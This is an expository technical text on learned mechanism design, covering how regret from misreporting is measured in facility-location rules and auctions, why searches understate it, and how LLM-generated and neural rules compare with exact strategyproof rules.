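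Suppose the other three people are at 0, 0 and 1, and the five points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.46, 0.55 and 0.9. The cost-minimizing rule builds at 0 and 1 if the report is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.46, at 0 and 0.55 if it is 0.55, and at 0 and 0.9 if it is 0.9. The person gains by misreporting in three of the 20 comparisons. The largest gain is 0.37, for a person at 0.46 who reports 0.55.

The pairwise estimate is also stricter than expected regret, because it uses the peak with the most to gain instead of one drawn from the distribution. In this example, with the fourth peak uniform on [0, 1], expected regret is 0.0625. The pairwise estimate with five points averages about 0.116, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of points grows. Golowich and colleagues used the pairwise estimate only for training and reported the standard estimate for the finished networks.

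*Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) instead trains a second network to produce the false bids. One network, the Auctioneer, runs the auction, and the other, the Misreporter, generates misreports. Training adjusts the Misreporter to raise the bidders' utility under the current auction, and adjusts the Auctioneer to raise revenue while keeping the gains from misreporting small. A trained Misreporter can produce a false bid for a new profile without a fresh search. But if its training lags behind the Auctioneer's, the measured regret will be too low.

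### What a finite search misses

Testing a limited number of lies never overstates regret on a given profile, because any gain it finds is real, but it can understate regret by missing better lies. If profitable lies fill 5% of the interval, ten random draws include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, and fifty draws with probability 0.92. Even when a draw is profitable, it usually isn't the best lie, so the measured regret is still too low.

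Lies with small gains tend to be the hardest to find. With peaks 0, 0, 0.26 and 1, the third person gains only by reporting a peak between 0.5 and 0.52. Ten random draws include such a lie 18% of the time, and fifty include one 64% of the time. The best of these lies gains the person 0.02 and, as the first section showed, nearly triples the social cost.

The error can be large in a setting that both facility studies tested, with four facilities and five people whose peaks are drawn uniformly. The cost-minimizing rule makes one of the two closest neighbours travel to the other's peak. If ties go to the left, the right-hand neighbour travels. With peaks at 0.1, 0.3, 0.34, 0.6 and 0.65, the person at 0.34 travels 0.04. If they report slightly more than 0.35, the closest pair becomes 0.6 and 0.65, and they get a facility about 0.01 away. Only reports between 0.35 and 0.38 help them.

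The expected regret of this rule is exactly 1/256 per person, or about 0.0039. On average, a search with ten random misreports finds about 0.0010 of this, and a search with fifty finds about 0.0026. Thach and colleagues measured a regret of 0.0007 for a rule whose average social cost equalled the lowest possible to five decimal places, so the rule must minimize cost on nearly every profile. If that rule breaks ties to the left, its expected regret is more than five times the measured figure.

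Longer searches find higher regret in auctions too. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of network to keep regret within a budget set as a share of revenue. They searched for lies with 50 gradient steps during training and 1,000 afterwards. The longer search found higher regret in 26 of 30 comparisons. The increase was usually modest, but for RegretNet with three bidders, ten items and a budget of 0.01% of revenue, measured regret rose from 0.9 to 3.7 times the budget.

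Training may make this problem worse. It penalizes only the gains that its own search finds, so it can favour a network whose profitable lies that search tends to miss. To check for this, Ivanov and colleagues searched one network for lies and tried them on another. With one bidder and two items, a network called EquivariantNet had a regret of 0.00071 when measured with lies found by searching it, and 0.00129 with lies found by searching a different network. In another experiment, which mixed auctions of different sizes, EquivariantNet earned suspiciously high revenue. Testing it with lies found on another network showed that its own search had badly underestimated its regret.

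### Averages, samples and selection

Even with a perfect search, a low average can hide large gains on rare profiles. Golowich and colleagues looked for the worst cases among 40 profiles for their three-facility network, whose average regret was 0.0009. In one profile, a person with a peak at 0.06 could have brought a facility exactly to their peak by reporting a location between 0.4 and 0.6. Publishing the largest gain found, or the 99th percentile, gives a planner a better idea of such cases than publishing the average.

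The average also depends on the distribution the profiles are drawn from. Thach and colleagues trained a network of the same kind on uniformly distributed peaks. With three facilities and five people, its measured regret was 0.0021 on new uniform profiles and 0.0059 on profiles from a normal distribution. The uniform figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate for a town whose residents cluster near the centre.

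Sampling error also adds uncertainty. Suppose a designer fixes a rule, draws 1,000 fresh profiles, and finds no profitable lie with a perfect search. If 0.3% of all profiles were open to manipulation, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so the designer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%. But if gains can approach 1, expected regret could still be almost 0.003. To show with the same confidence that expected regret is below 0.0005, the designer would need about 6,000 profiles with no profitable lie. If the search finds a lie only 40% of the time when one exists, the number rises to 15,000.

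Expected regret is easier to bound when the largest possible gain is limited. With four facilities and five people on [0, 1], the cost-minimizing rule never leaves anyone more than 0.25 from a facility, so nobody can gain more than that. A sample of 1,000 profiles with no profitable lies would limit expected regret to 0.00075.

These calculations assume that the designer chose the rule before drawing the profiles. If the designer instead tries many rules on the same profiles and keeps one with low measured regret, it will often be a rule whose profitable lies the search missed by chance. In each run, Thach and colleagues had a language model propose 16 new rules in each of 20 generations, about 320 in all, and scored them on 1,000 profiles. Suppose a rule is open to manipulation on 0.2% of profiles, and the search finds a lie on 40% of those. About 45 of every 100 such rules would show zero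 regret on the 1,000 profiles and so look strategyproof.

Both facility studies therefore report regret on separate test profiles. This corrects the bias from selection, as long as nobody uses the test results for further selection. It doesn't correct for a weak search, because the test search is the same kind used in training or only somewhat more thorough.

### A rule with zero measured regret

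One rule from Thach and colleagues' experiments shows how far a measured regret of zero can be trusted. The language model wrote it as a short program for placing two facilities when some people count more than others:

1. Sort the people by reported peak, keeping track of their weights.
2. Split the list in the middle. If the number of people is odd, the right group gets the extra person.
3. In each group, add up the weights from left to right, and build at the first peak where the running total reaches half of the group's weight.

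The rule had zero measured regret for five people with weights 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Thach and colleagues then found a case where someone can gain by misreporting. Six people have weights 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 and peaks at 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1. The third person considers reporting 0.85, just to the right of 11/13.

| | Left group (weights) | Right group (weights) | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
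| Everyone honest | 0 (5), 1/13 (5), 10/13 (5) | 11/13 (1), 12/13 (1), 1 (1) | 1/13 and 12/13 |
| Third person reports 0.85 | 0 (5), 1/13 (5), 11/13 (1) | 0.85 (5), 12/13 (1), 1 (1) | 1/13 and 0.85 |

When everyone is honest, the left group has a total weight of 15. The running total is 5 at the first peak and 10 at the second, so it passes the halfway mark of 7.5 at 1/13. The right group has a total weight of 3, and its running total passes the halfway mark of 1.5 at 12/13. The third person's nearest facility is at 12/13, which is 2/13 away, or about 0.154.

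By reporting 0.85, the third person trades places with the person at 11/13 and joins the right group. They now hold 5 of that group's 7 units of weight, so the rule builds at their report, and their true cost falls to about 0.081. As the false report approaches 11/13, their cost and their gain both approach 1/13, or about 0.077. Any report between 11/13 and 12/13 lowers their cost. Even on this profile, ten random misreports would all miss that range 45% of the time.

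Nobody had tested the rule with six people or with these weights, so the search did not overlook this lie. In the setting that Thach and colleagues did test, the correct regret is zero. They explain that the rule always builds at the first and fourth peaks in that setting, but the program doesn't always do so. For example, it builds at the second and fourth peaks if the person with weight 5 is second from the left. The rule is still strategyproof for five people with the weights they tested, but for a different reason.

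One facility always goes to the person with weight 5, who therefore has no reason to lie. If at least two of the other four people are to their left, the second facility goes to the leftmost report. Otherwise it goes to the third-lowest of the other four reports, which is to the right. One of the four can change which case applies only by pretending to be on the other side of the heavy person, but this moves the second facility to that side, where it is no use to them. Without switching sides, they can only push the second facility further from their own peak.

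A measured regret of zero may not hold for a different number of people or different weights. Thach and colleagues also tested rules developed for five people on profiles with ten. With four facilities and uniform peaks, the measured regret rose from 0.0007 to at least 0.0044. They argue that readable rules are valuable because people can check them, and this rule is a good example. Its program is short enough for people to find a counterexample and write a proof, which they could not do for a neural network with thousands of weights.

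### Statistical guarantees

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, prove a bound on the error when the gain from lying is estimated from a sample. They measure the average gain available to a participant who must choose a lie without knowing the others' reports, the standard behind Bayesian incentive compatibility. For every pair of a true value and a false report on a grid, they average the gain over N samples of the other participants' values, and then take the largest average. The standard estimate for facility rules instead finds the best lie for each profile and then averages the gains.

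A grid search can miss a profitable lie because utility can jump between grid points. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 1, so an honest bid earns nothing, and the highest rival bids in four samples are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Bidding just above 0.4 wins half the time and earns 0.30 on average. A grid with steps of 0.25 does nearly as well, because a bid of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average. If the four rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85 instead, a bid just above 0.85 always wins and earns 0.15. But the grid contains no profitable bid, since a bid of 0.75 always loses and a bid of 1 leaves no profit.

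Balcan and colleagues therefore require the jumps to be spread out, so that only a few samples have a jump in any short interval. They prove this spread is very likely when no narrow range of values is too probable. The error of the estimate then shrinks roughly as 1/√N for first-price auctions and several other common kinds.

The guarantee covers every rule in a given class at once, so it remains valid if the designer picks the rule with the lowest measured gain. But it requires a lot of data. With two bidders, one item and utilities between −1 and 1, the part of the bound that comes from sampling is 0.15 for 10,000 samples and 0.018 for a million, at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 450 million samples. For auctions of several items, the bound contains a factor of (n + 1)^(2ℓ), where n is the number of bidders and ℓ the number of items. With two bidders and ten items, this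 factor is about 3.5 billion. These bounds allow for the worst case, and the actual error is probably much smaller, but a designer can't prove that from the theorem.

Dütting and colleagues proved a similar theorem for RegretNet. It bounds how far expected regret can exceed measured regret, whichever network training selects, and the bound shrinks as the training sample grows. One term of the bound grows with network size. For one of their larger designs, which has five hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on 640,000 profiles, this term is about 0.8 before it is multiplied by a logarithm and an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes that no bundle is worth more than 1, so a bound of that size is uninformative. It also assumes that measured regret uses the best lie on every profile, which gradient ascent may not find.

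Worst-case regret depends on every possible profile, regardless of how likely each one is, so no sample of any size can establish it on its own. Balcan and colleagues leave it out for this reason.

### Certifying a network

A designer who knows how a network works internally can replace the search for lies with an exact calculation. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) does this with integer programming. Many networks consist of units that either pass on their input or output zero. For a given set of active units, the network's output is a linear function of the report. An integer program represents each unit's state with a variable that is 0 or 1, finds the best lie across all combinations, and proves that no better lie exists for that profile.

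This method works only on a modified RegretNet. The study replaces softmax, the smooth function RegretNet uses to turn scores into probabilities, with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. RegretNet also multiplies bids by network outputs to ensure that nobody pays more than they bid for what they receive. Because this product isn't linear, the designer can either solve a harder, nonconvex program or drop the guarantee and penalize overcharging during training. The study produced certified auctions for several settings, including one with two bidders and two items whose optimal auction is unknown.

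A certificate for one profile doesn't cover any other, so sampling error remains. Integer programs can also take a very long time to solve as networks grow.

The facility networks of Golowich and colleagues look like easier candidates. They have four layers of 40 piecewise-linear units and involve no payments, and the distance to the nearest facility is also piecewise linear. An integer program could in principle treat both the lie and everyone's peak as unknowns, and so find the worst-case regret over all profiles. It would need two copies of the network, one for the honest report and one for the lie, or 320 units in total. This would give a planner the worst-case epsilon they need, with a guarantee comparable to Rogowski and Dziubiński's exact check of rules for street networks.

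### Testing live auctions

A bidder in a real auction usually can't inspect the rule and knows only their own bids and results. This matters in online advertising, where several major exchanges switched to first-price auctions around 2018, according to Balcan and colleagues. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie and colleagues, 2018) presents tests that an advertiser can run.

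An advertiser can search for profitable lies by changing its bids in some auctions and comparing the profits. Suppose it values a slot at $10, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be $6 or $9. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest rival bid, bidding honestly earns $2.50 on average and bidding $8 earns $2.00. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, bidding honestly earns nothing and bidding $8 earns $1.00 on average. A few hundred auctions would be enough to distinguish the two rules.

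Small gains are much harder to detect. If profit varies by about $2 from one auction to the next, the advertiser needs around 320,000 auctions with honest bids and as many with altered bids to detect a difference of one cent. An advertiser with a large budget may have that many, but a resident who votes once on a library site can't run such a test. The test also doesn't cover lies that the advertiser didn't try. But it uses the rivals' actual bids, so the advertiser doesn't have to assume anything about how those bids are distributed or whether they are honest.

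Repeated auctions create another problem, because the seller may learn from past bids. Suppose an exchange sees that the advertiser regularly bids $10 and sets a minimum price of $9.50. The advertiser's average profit in the second-price auction falls from $2.50 to $0.50. Honest bidding was the best choice in each separate auction, but lower bids might have kept the minimum price down. Comparing honest and altered bids on the same day won't reveal this gain, because both are subject to the same minimum price. To measure it, the advertiser has to bid low in a part of the market that has its own minimum price, and keep doing so long enough for the exchange to adjust that minimum.

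## What mechanisms learned under a regret limit achieve

A designer can include measured regret in the score that guides a computer's search for a mechanism, so that the search favors rules with low social cost and little gain from lying. Golowich and colleagues did this for facility location with neural networks in 2018, and Thach and colleagues did it with short programs written by a language model in 2025.

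Both studies estimated regret by searching for profitable misreports, so the true regret is probably higher than the figures below. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) makes the same point about learned auctions.

### A penalty that grows during training

Golowich and colleagues' network, RegretNet-nm, takes the n reported peaks and outputs K locations. It can represent rules that reward lying, unlike MoulinNet, so its training has to discourage them. The training adjusts the network's weights to minimize

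C + λR + ρR²,

where C is the average cost per person on sampled profiles and R is the pairwise regret of the person with the most to gain. The numbers λ and ρ set the strength of the penalty. After every 50 adjustments of the weights, the computer replaces λ with

λ + ρR.

Mathematicians call this an augmented Lagrangian method. When R is small, R² is negligible and the penalty is about λ times the regret. If λ is 2, a change that raises regret by 0.001 lowers the total only if it also cuts the average cost by more than 0.002. Since R is never negative, λ never falls. Golowich and colleagues updated λ 1,000 times. With ρ = 1 and regret constant at 0.002, that many updates would raise λ by 2.

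In this method, the designer chooses ρ and the length of training but not epsilon, and finds out after training how much regret remains. Golowich and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest regret on the training data.

### A threshold that the designer states

Thach and colleagues call their method LLMMech. It gives each program the score

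average social cost + (1 if measured regret exceeds ε, otherwise 0),

and a lower score is better. On the interval [0, 1] the average cost cannot exceed 1, so a program over the threshold never outranks one within it.

The language model, GPT-4o mini, first writes 16 programs. In each of 20 generations it writes 16 more, and the best 16 of the 32 survive. With some prompts, the model receives two existing programs and must write a completely different one. With others, it receives one program and its score. It must change the parameter settings if the score is below 1, but if the score is 1 or more, it is told that the rule is not strategyproof and must revise it. In a variant called LLMMech-e, the model also writes new prompts whenever the three best scores have not changed for three generations. A run took between half an hour and an hour.

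A planner who judges that residents would not lie for an average gain below 0.001 can set the threshold ε to 0.001, but cannot express that judgement by choosing a value of ρ. However, a threshold gives the search less information. Reducing regret further does not improve the score of a program just within the threshold. Among programs that exceed it, the ranking depends only on social cost, so one with a regret of 0.3 can outrank one with a regret of 0.0011. A designer also could not train a network this way by gradient descent, because the penalty is flat on either side of the threshold and its gradient there is zero.

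A network can still be trained to a stated regret limit if the penalty weight on regret, λ, can fall as well as rise. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) trains a version of RegretNet for auctions this way. It starts λ at 50, raises it when measured regret is above 0.0001, and lowers it when regret is below that. When λ is 50, an extra 0.0001 of regret is worthwhile in training only if it adds at least 0.005 of revenue, in an auction where bids run from 0 to 1.

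### Neural networks in 2018

Golowich and colleagues tested their networks on 2,000 new profiles of five people with equal weights and peaks drawn from a uniform distribution. The table gives the average cost per person. MoulinNet and the percentile rules are exactly strategyproof.

| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | Regret of RegretNet-nm | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
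| 1 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.0003 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0837 | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0708 |
| 3 | 0.0335 | 0.0353 | 0.0376 | 0.0009 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0024 | 0.0083 |

RegretNet-nm never beat the best percentile rule. With four facilities, it had a regret of 0.0024, and its social cost was slightly higher than that of a rule with no regret. Golowich and colleagues treat social costs within 0.001 of each other as tied, but even in a tie, the planner accepts some regret without lowering the social cost.

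The training is at fault, since a planner could have achieved a lower cost with the same regret. In this setting the cost-minimizing rule has an expected regret of about 0.0039. Using it 61% of the time and the percentile rule otherwise would keep expected regret at 0.0024, with an average cost of about 0.0117, a third less than the network's.

The network's facility locations help explain the result. With two or three facilities, it learned to place them at roughly fixed ranks among the reports, much as the percentile rules do.

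The network did better on problems that the standard rules fit badly. With nine people, three facilities and a weight of 5 on two of the people, its social cost was 0.041 at a regret of 0.0005, compared with 0.043 for MoulinNet and 0.053 for the best dictatorial rule. Golowich and colleagues also tried correlated peaks, where one person's peak is drawn uniformly and every other peak is one of three functions of it, plus a little noise. When each person's function was drawn independently, the network's social cost was 0.0204 at a regret of 0.0003, compared with 0.0216 for the best percentile rule. When each function occurred exactly once, a dictatorial rule did just as well as the network (0.0173 against 0.0174).

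Slack may not explain these gains over MoulinNet. RegretNet-nm can also approximate strategyproof rules that MoulinNet cannot represent, and training may have left either network with a rule worse than the best it can represent.

### Programs in 2025

Thach and colleagues' main tests give one of five people a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1. With uniform peaks, the average weighted costs on 1,000 new profiles were as follows, with measured regret in brackets:

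| Facilities | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | LLMMech-e | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14948 | 0.14983 (0.00027) | 0.14948 (0) | 0.14948 |
| 2 | 0.05382 | 0.06320 (0.00035) | 0.05241 (0) | 0.04377 |
| 3 | 0.02555 | 0.03912 (0.00088) | 0.02085 (0.00173) | 0.01633 |
| 4 | 0.01239 | 0.03085 (0.00026) | 0.00856 (0.00030) | 0.00473 |

With one facility, allowing some regret cannot lower the cost, because the weighted median is strategyproof and already has the lowest possible cost. The programs matched that cost in every such test. RegretNet-nm had some regret and a higher cost than the weighted median. With ten people, two of them with a weight of 5, its cost was 0.2151 at a regret of 0.0014, compared with 0.2089 for the weighted median.

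With three and four facilities, the programs cost 18% and 31% less than MoulinNet and closed about half of the gap to the lowest possible cost. Their regret was 8% of the average cost with three facilities and 3.5% with four. (Both shares are roughly halved if the person with weight 5 always has a facility at their peak, since the average cost of the people who might lie is then 9/4 times the weighted average.)

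RegretNet-nm did much worse than the programs at similar regret. One reason is that Thach and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 profiles in these tests. In a test with four facilities and equal weights, training on 25,000 profiles lowered its cost from 0.0463 to 0.0200. That was still above the best percentile rule's 0.0168, and the network had a regret of 0.0016. The programs also perform better when the distribution changes. A network trained on uniformly distributed peaks to place one facility had an average cost of 0.274 when the peaks were crowded near 0, while the program's was 0.054, the lowest possible.

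Programs developed for five people are less reliable in larger groups. With 25 people, three facilities and equal weights, the best program had a social cost of 0.101, which is 36% higher than that of the best percentile rule.

### How much of the saving comes from slack

MoulinNet's cost is a poor guide to what exact rules can achieve. In the test with four facilities, the planner could build at the peak reported by the person with weight 5 and at the lowest, second-lowest and highest of the other four reports. A separate generalized median rule places each facility, so nobody can gain by lying. The one person without a facility always lives between two neighbours who have one and travels to the nearer, an average distance of 1/12. Dividing by the total weight of 9 gives an average cost of 0.0093. MoulinNet can represent this rule, but its cost after training was 0.0124.

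With three facilities, the planner can build at the peak of the person with weight 5 and at the lowest and highest reports of the other four. If all four are on the same side of that person, the planner builds at the second-nearest report instead of the nearest. The person with weight 5 always has a facility at their peak. Anyone else without a facility at their peak can only move a facility further away by lying, or leave the facilities where they are.

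The cost of this rule depends on where the person with weight 5 comes in the order of peaks, and all five positions are equally likely. In three positions, the two people without a facility each travel 1/12 on average. In the other two positions, these two people are neighbours between the same two facilities and each travel 1/8 on average. The total distance averages 0.2, so the weighted cost is 0.2/9, or 0.0222.

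The programs with slack have a social cost about 6% lower than these exact rules with three facilities and about 8% lower with four. Better exact rules may exist, and they would reduce this difference further.

Several of the programs themselves show how well a rule can do without slack. The two-facility program in the table is the one that splits the list of people in the middle. It is exactly strategyproof for those weights, and it cost less than either network. Another program places four facilities for ten people, two of whom have a weight of 5. The language model described it as a clustering method, but the code does something simpler:

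1. Write each person's peak as many times as their weight, which gives a list of 18 entries.
2. Sort the list.
3. Build at the 3rd, 8th, 13th and 18th entries.

People cannot misreport their weights, so this is a percentile rule on a longer list, and it is strategyproof. With peaks drawn from a normal distribution, its social cost was 0.01626, compared with 0.01674 for MoulinNet and 0.02252 for RegretNet-nm, which also had some regret.

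In another test, with two facilities and peaks crowded near 1, one program had a regret of 0.00038 and a social cost of 0.01304. A program that the search had developed for uniform peaks had no measured regret on the same test, but its social cost was 1.5% higher, at 0.01324.

Thach and colleagues also ran the search with ε set to zero on ten randomly chosen sets of weights. The resulting programs still generally beat both networks and the standard rules. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from searching more effectively among rules with little or no regret, which would also help a planner who insists on zero regret.

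### When the threshold rules nothing out

In at least seven of the weighted tests with several facilities, the program's social cost equalled the lowest possible cost to five decimal places, so the program must have minimized cost on nearly every profile. The regret limit was therefore above the measured regret of the cost-minimizing rule, and a planner who ignored incentives would have reached much the same result.

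The measured regret of these programs ranged from 0.00017 to 0.00404. The highest regret occurred in a test with two facilities and normally distributed peaks, where it was 17.5% of the average cost of 0.02303. The program behaves like the cost-minimizing rule, so it probably also allows the large gains on rare profiles that make that rule easy to exploit.

The thresholds were this loose because Thach and colleagues, except where they state otherwise, set ε to the lowest regret that RegretNet-nm reached in training. That figure is unrelated to how much a resident must stand to gain before lying becomes worthwhile. In the test with normal peaks, the network's regret on new profiles was 0.00038, less than a tenth of the regret of the program that met the threshold.

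### Varying epsilon

Thach and colleagues also ran LLMMech-e with the regret threshold ε set to 0, 0.0005, 0.0008 and 0.001, using ten sets of weights for each value. The tests had ten people, five facilities and peaks crowded near 1. Measured regret was always zero when ε was zero, and below ε otherwise. They conclude that the best ε for this problem seems to lie between 0.0005 and 0.0008, where social cost improves significantly and regret stays below that of the cost-minimizing rule.

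Social cost alone cannot justify an upper end to that range. Raising the threshold adds programs and removes none, so the lowest attainable cost can only fall or stay the same. If a run with a higher ε returns a more expensive program, the search has failed to find a cheaper one that the threshold allows. (On new profiles, a program can also do worse by chance.)

Some failures of this kind are to be expected, because each run tries only about 320 programs and the language model's output is partly random. A designer can avoid them by recording the cost and regret of every program from every run, then choosing the lowest-cost program whose regret is within each threshold. The cost on the profiles used for scoring then cannot rise as ε increases.

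A better search might also find programs with lower social cost at the same threshold. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed search procedures with coding agents that plan their own work, on routing and scheduling problems. The agents generally matched or beat the fixed procedures, although one fixed procedure did better on a scheduling problem when both used the same model. LLMMech is a fixed procedure built around a small model from 2024, so its results probably understate what a program can achieve within a given ε.

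The upper limit on ε has to depend on how large a gain people would bother to lie for. Even 0.0005, the bottom of the range that Thach and colleagues prefer, is not obviously negligible in this experiment. In a similar test with four facilities, the lowest possible average cost was 0.0055, about ten times as much, and a fifth facility would reduce it further.

### A comparison with random mixing

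A learned rule should at least beat a lottery between two simpler rules with the same regret. In the test with two facilities and normal peaks, the best dictatorial rule costs 0.03360 with no regret, and the program that matches the lowest possible cost has a cost of 0.02303 and a regret of 0.00404. Using that program 6.7% of the time and the dictatorial rule otherwise limits regret to 0.00027, and the average cost is

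0.933 × 0.03360 + 0.067 × 0.02303 ≈ 0.0329.

Another program, which the search had developed for uniform peaks, had the same measured regret of 0.00027 and a social cost of 0.02760, 16% below the lottery's. This looks like clear evidence that a rule designed for a small slack can do much better than mixing.

However, the planner can lower the lottery's cost by replacing the dictatorial rule with a MoulinNet. One that Thach and colleagues trained on uniform peaks had no regret and a social cost of 0.02821 on the same test. (The MoulinNet trained on normal peaks did worse, at 0.03402, another sign that MoulinNet training often stops short of the optimum.) Mixing the better MoulinNet with the cost-minimizing program in the same proportions gives an average cost of 0.0279. The learned program's cost is only about 1% lower than this lottery's.

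The program for four facilities and uniform peaks does no better by this standard. The planner could match its cost of 0.00856 with a lottery that uses the exact rule, with a cost of 0.0093, about 85% of the time and the cost-minimizing rule otherwise. With equal weights, Thach and colleagues measured a regret of 0.0007 for a program that minimizes cost. Even if that regret were twice as high with unequal weights, the lottery's regret would be about 0.0002, below the first program's 0.0003.

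A planner may still prefer the program, because it always gives the same answer for the same reports. Another reason is that a lottery limits people's gains from misreporting only if they judge it by their average distance from the facility.

### Work in 2026

More recently, Guo and colleagues applied these methods to single-item auctions for bidders whose valuations are correlated. They compare revenue with an upper bound that no strategyproof auction is guaranteed to reach. On one set of test distributions, their version of RegretNet fell short of the bound by 2.7% on average. Their main method, which trains a small network to imitate the allocation behind the bound without measuring regret, fell short by 0.26%.

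Both kinds of auction passed an exact check of strategyproofness, so requiring exactness does not explain the difference between them. The difference suggests that penalizing regret during training can be a poor way to find a good exact mechanism. The comparison somewhat favours the main method, because it requires the distribution of valuations, while RegretNet requires only samples. RegretNet also involved training two larger networks in the same number of steps.

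For facilities on street networks, Rogowski and Dziubiński give a lower bound for all strategyproof rules, which neither of the facility studies above does. For three people on a cycle, the worst-case cost of their certified rule is 10.7% above the minimum. The lower bound implies that a better strategyproof rule could remove at most 4.8 percentage points of this excess, and that only slack could remove the other 5.9. No comparable bound exists for the average costs in the tests above, so nobody knows how much of the programs' remaining advantage depends on slack.

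*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) applies the threshold penalty to fairness. Its programs choose which public projects a city should fund, given residents' votes. A program loses a point for each election in which its fairness score falls below ε, and the total is averaged over all elections. LLMMech instead applies its penalty once, to the average regret. Penalizing each profile separately would work well for regret, because the score would then depend on how often someone can gain more than ε, and a few large gains would count even if the average were low.

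On votes with at least 1,000 residents, one of the generated rules achieved 81% of the highest possible welfare with a fairness score of 0.90, compared with 80% and 0.93 for a leading hand-designed rule. The study treats the votes as truthful and does not measure how much a resident could gain by misreporting.

### When people respond to the rule

The facility costs above assume truthful reports. In the earlier example with four facilities and peaks at 0.1, 0.3, 0.34, 0.6 and 0.65, the person at 0.34 can gain 0.029 under the cost-minimizing rule by reporting 0.351. The person at 0.65 must then travel 0.05, and the social cost rises by about 50%, from 0.04 to 0.061.

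A designer can instead score each rule by what happens after people respond to it. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for hospital payment rules. A language model edits the rules, and a simulation predicts how care teams will react. The teams may, for instance, exaggerate how ill patients are to raise the payment, or turn away difficult cases. The score subtracts weighted penalties for such behaviour, but there is no limit on regret.

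Stricter audits in the simulation stopped the exaggeration but more than doubled the preference for easy patients. A designer who measured only the gain from false records would have missed that increase. The search then found a rule that eliminated the exaggeration, halved the number of rejected patients and kept most of the hospital's funds. However, the search could also adjust some of the formulas for how the simulated teams react, so the improvement may not come from the payment rules alone. Real teams may also react differently.

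## Whether the slack can be removed afterwards

A designer who doubts that people will ignore small gains from lying can still allow those gains while searching for a rule, then change the finished rule to remove them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of its advantage the rule keeps after the change.

The revelation principle suggests a simple repair, letting everyone choose the outcome they like best from those the rule offers, but this can be expensive. Suppose half of a software company's customers are hobbyists, who would pay $10 for the basic version and have no use for the premium one. The other half are firms, which would pay $11 for the basic version and $100 for the premium one. The company asks customers which they are, and sells hobbyists the basic version for $10 and firms the premium version for $100. A firm can gain only $1 by posing as a hobbyist. But if the company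 lets customers choose, every firm takes the basic version, and average revenue falls from $55 to $10. Cutting the premium price to $99 also removes the firms' reason to lie, and lowers average revenue by only 50 cents.

Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, turn such price cuts into a general method. They assume that each participant has one of finitely many types, where a type is a complete description of someone's preferences, and that the designer knows how likely each type is. The method starts from a rule under which no type can gain more than ε on average by lying when the others are honest, and makes it exactly Bayesian incentive compatible.

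### Reassigning types and cutting prices

Suppose a theatre sells one ticket to each customer. Three types of customer are equally common, and they value the tickets as follows:

| Customer | Matinee | Evening | Gala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Tourist | $52 | $74 | $95 |
| Regular | $56 | $74 | $92 |

The theatre asks customers for their type, then sells students the matinee for $50, tourists the evening show for $70 and regulars the gala for $90. A tourist's surplus, the value of the ticket minus its price, is $4, and posing as a regular would raise it to $5. A regular's surplus is $2, and would be $4 as a tourist or $6 as a student. The largest gain from lying is therefore $4. The method removes these gains in four steps:

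1. Draw an arrow from each type to every other type whose ticket and price it likes at least as much as its own. Here the arrows run from tourist to regular, from regular to tourist, and from regular to student.
2. If the arrows form a loop in which somebody strictly gains, give each type in the loop the offer it points to. Tourists now get the gala for $90 and regulars the evening show for $70.
3. Regulars could still gain $2 by posing as students, so lower their price. At $69, tourists like the evening show as much as the gala, and a further cut would tempt them to pose as regulars.
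4. Lower both prices together by another $1. The evening show now costs $68 and the gala $89, and nobody can gain by lying.

| | Average value of tickets to customers | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | $72 | $70 |
| After the swap | $73 | $70 |
| After the price cuts | $73 | $69 |

Welfare here is the total value customers get from their tickets, which equals their surplus plus what they pay. The swap leaves total payments unchanged and makes no one in the loop worse off, so it cannot lower welfare. The price cuts only move money from the theatre to its customers.

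If tourists were twice as common as regulars, the theatre would move every regular to the evening show but only half of the tourists, chosen at random, to the gala, so it would sell as many of each ticket as before. With several participants, the method uses the average outcome each type can expect, given the likely reports of the others. To make a swap, the rule sometimes replaces the type a participant reported with a different one. It still enters each type as often as people reported it before, so the other participants' prospects stay the same.

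### What the repair costs

The average loss of revenue is at most ε times the number of types, summed over the participants. For the theatre, this limit is $12 and the actual loss is $1.

The loss can be much larger when each price cut forces another. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types and 1,000 different tickets. Type 1 values ticket 1 at $1. Every other type j values ticket j at $j, ticket j − 1 at one cent less, and all other tickets at nothing. If each type pays full value for its own ticket, average revenue is $500.50, and nobody can gain more than 99 cents by lying. To stop type 2 from taking ticket 1, the seller has to lower the price of ticket 2 to $1.01. Ticket 3 must then cost no more than $1.02, and so on up the list, which reduces average revenue to about $6.

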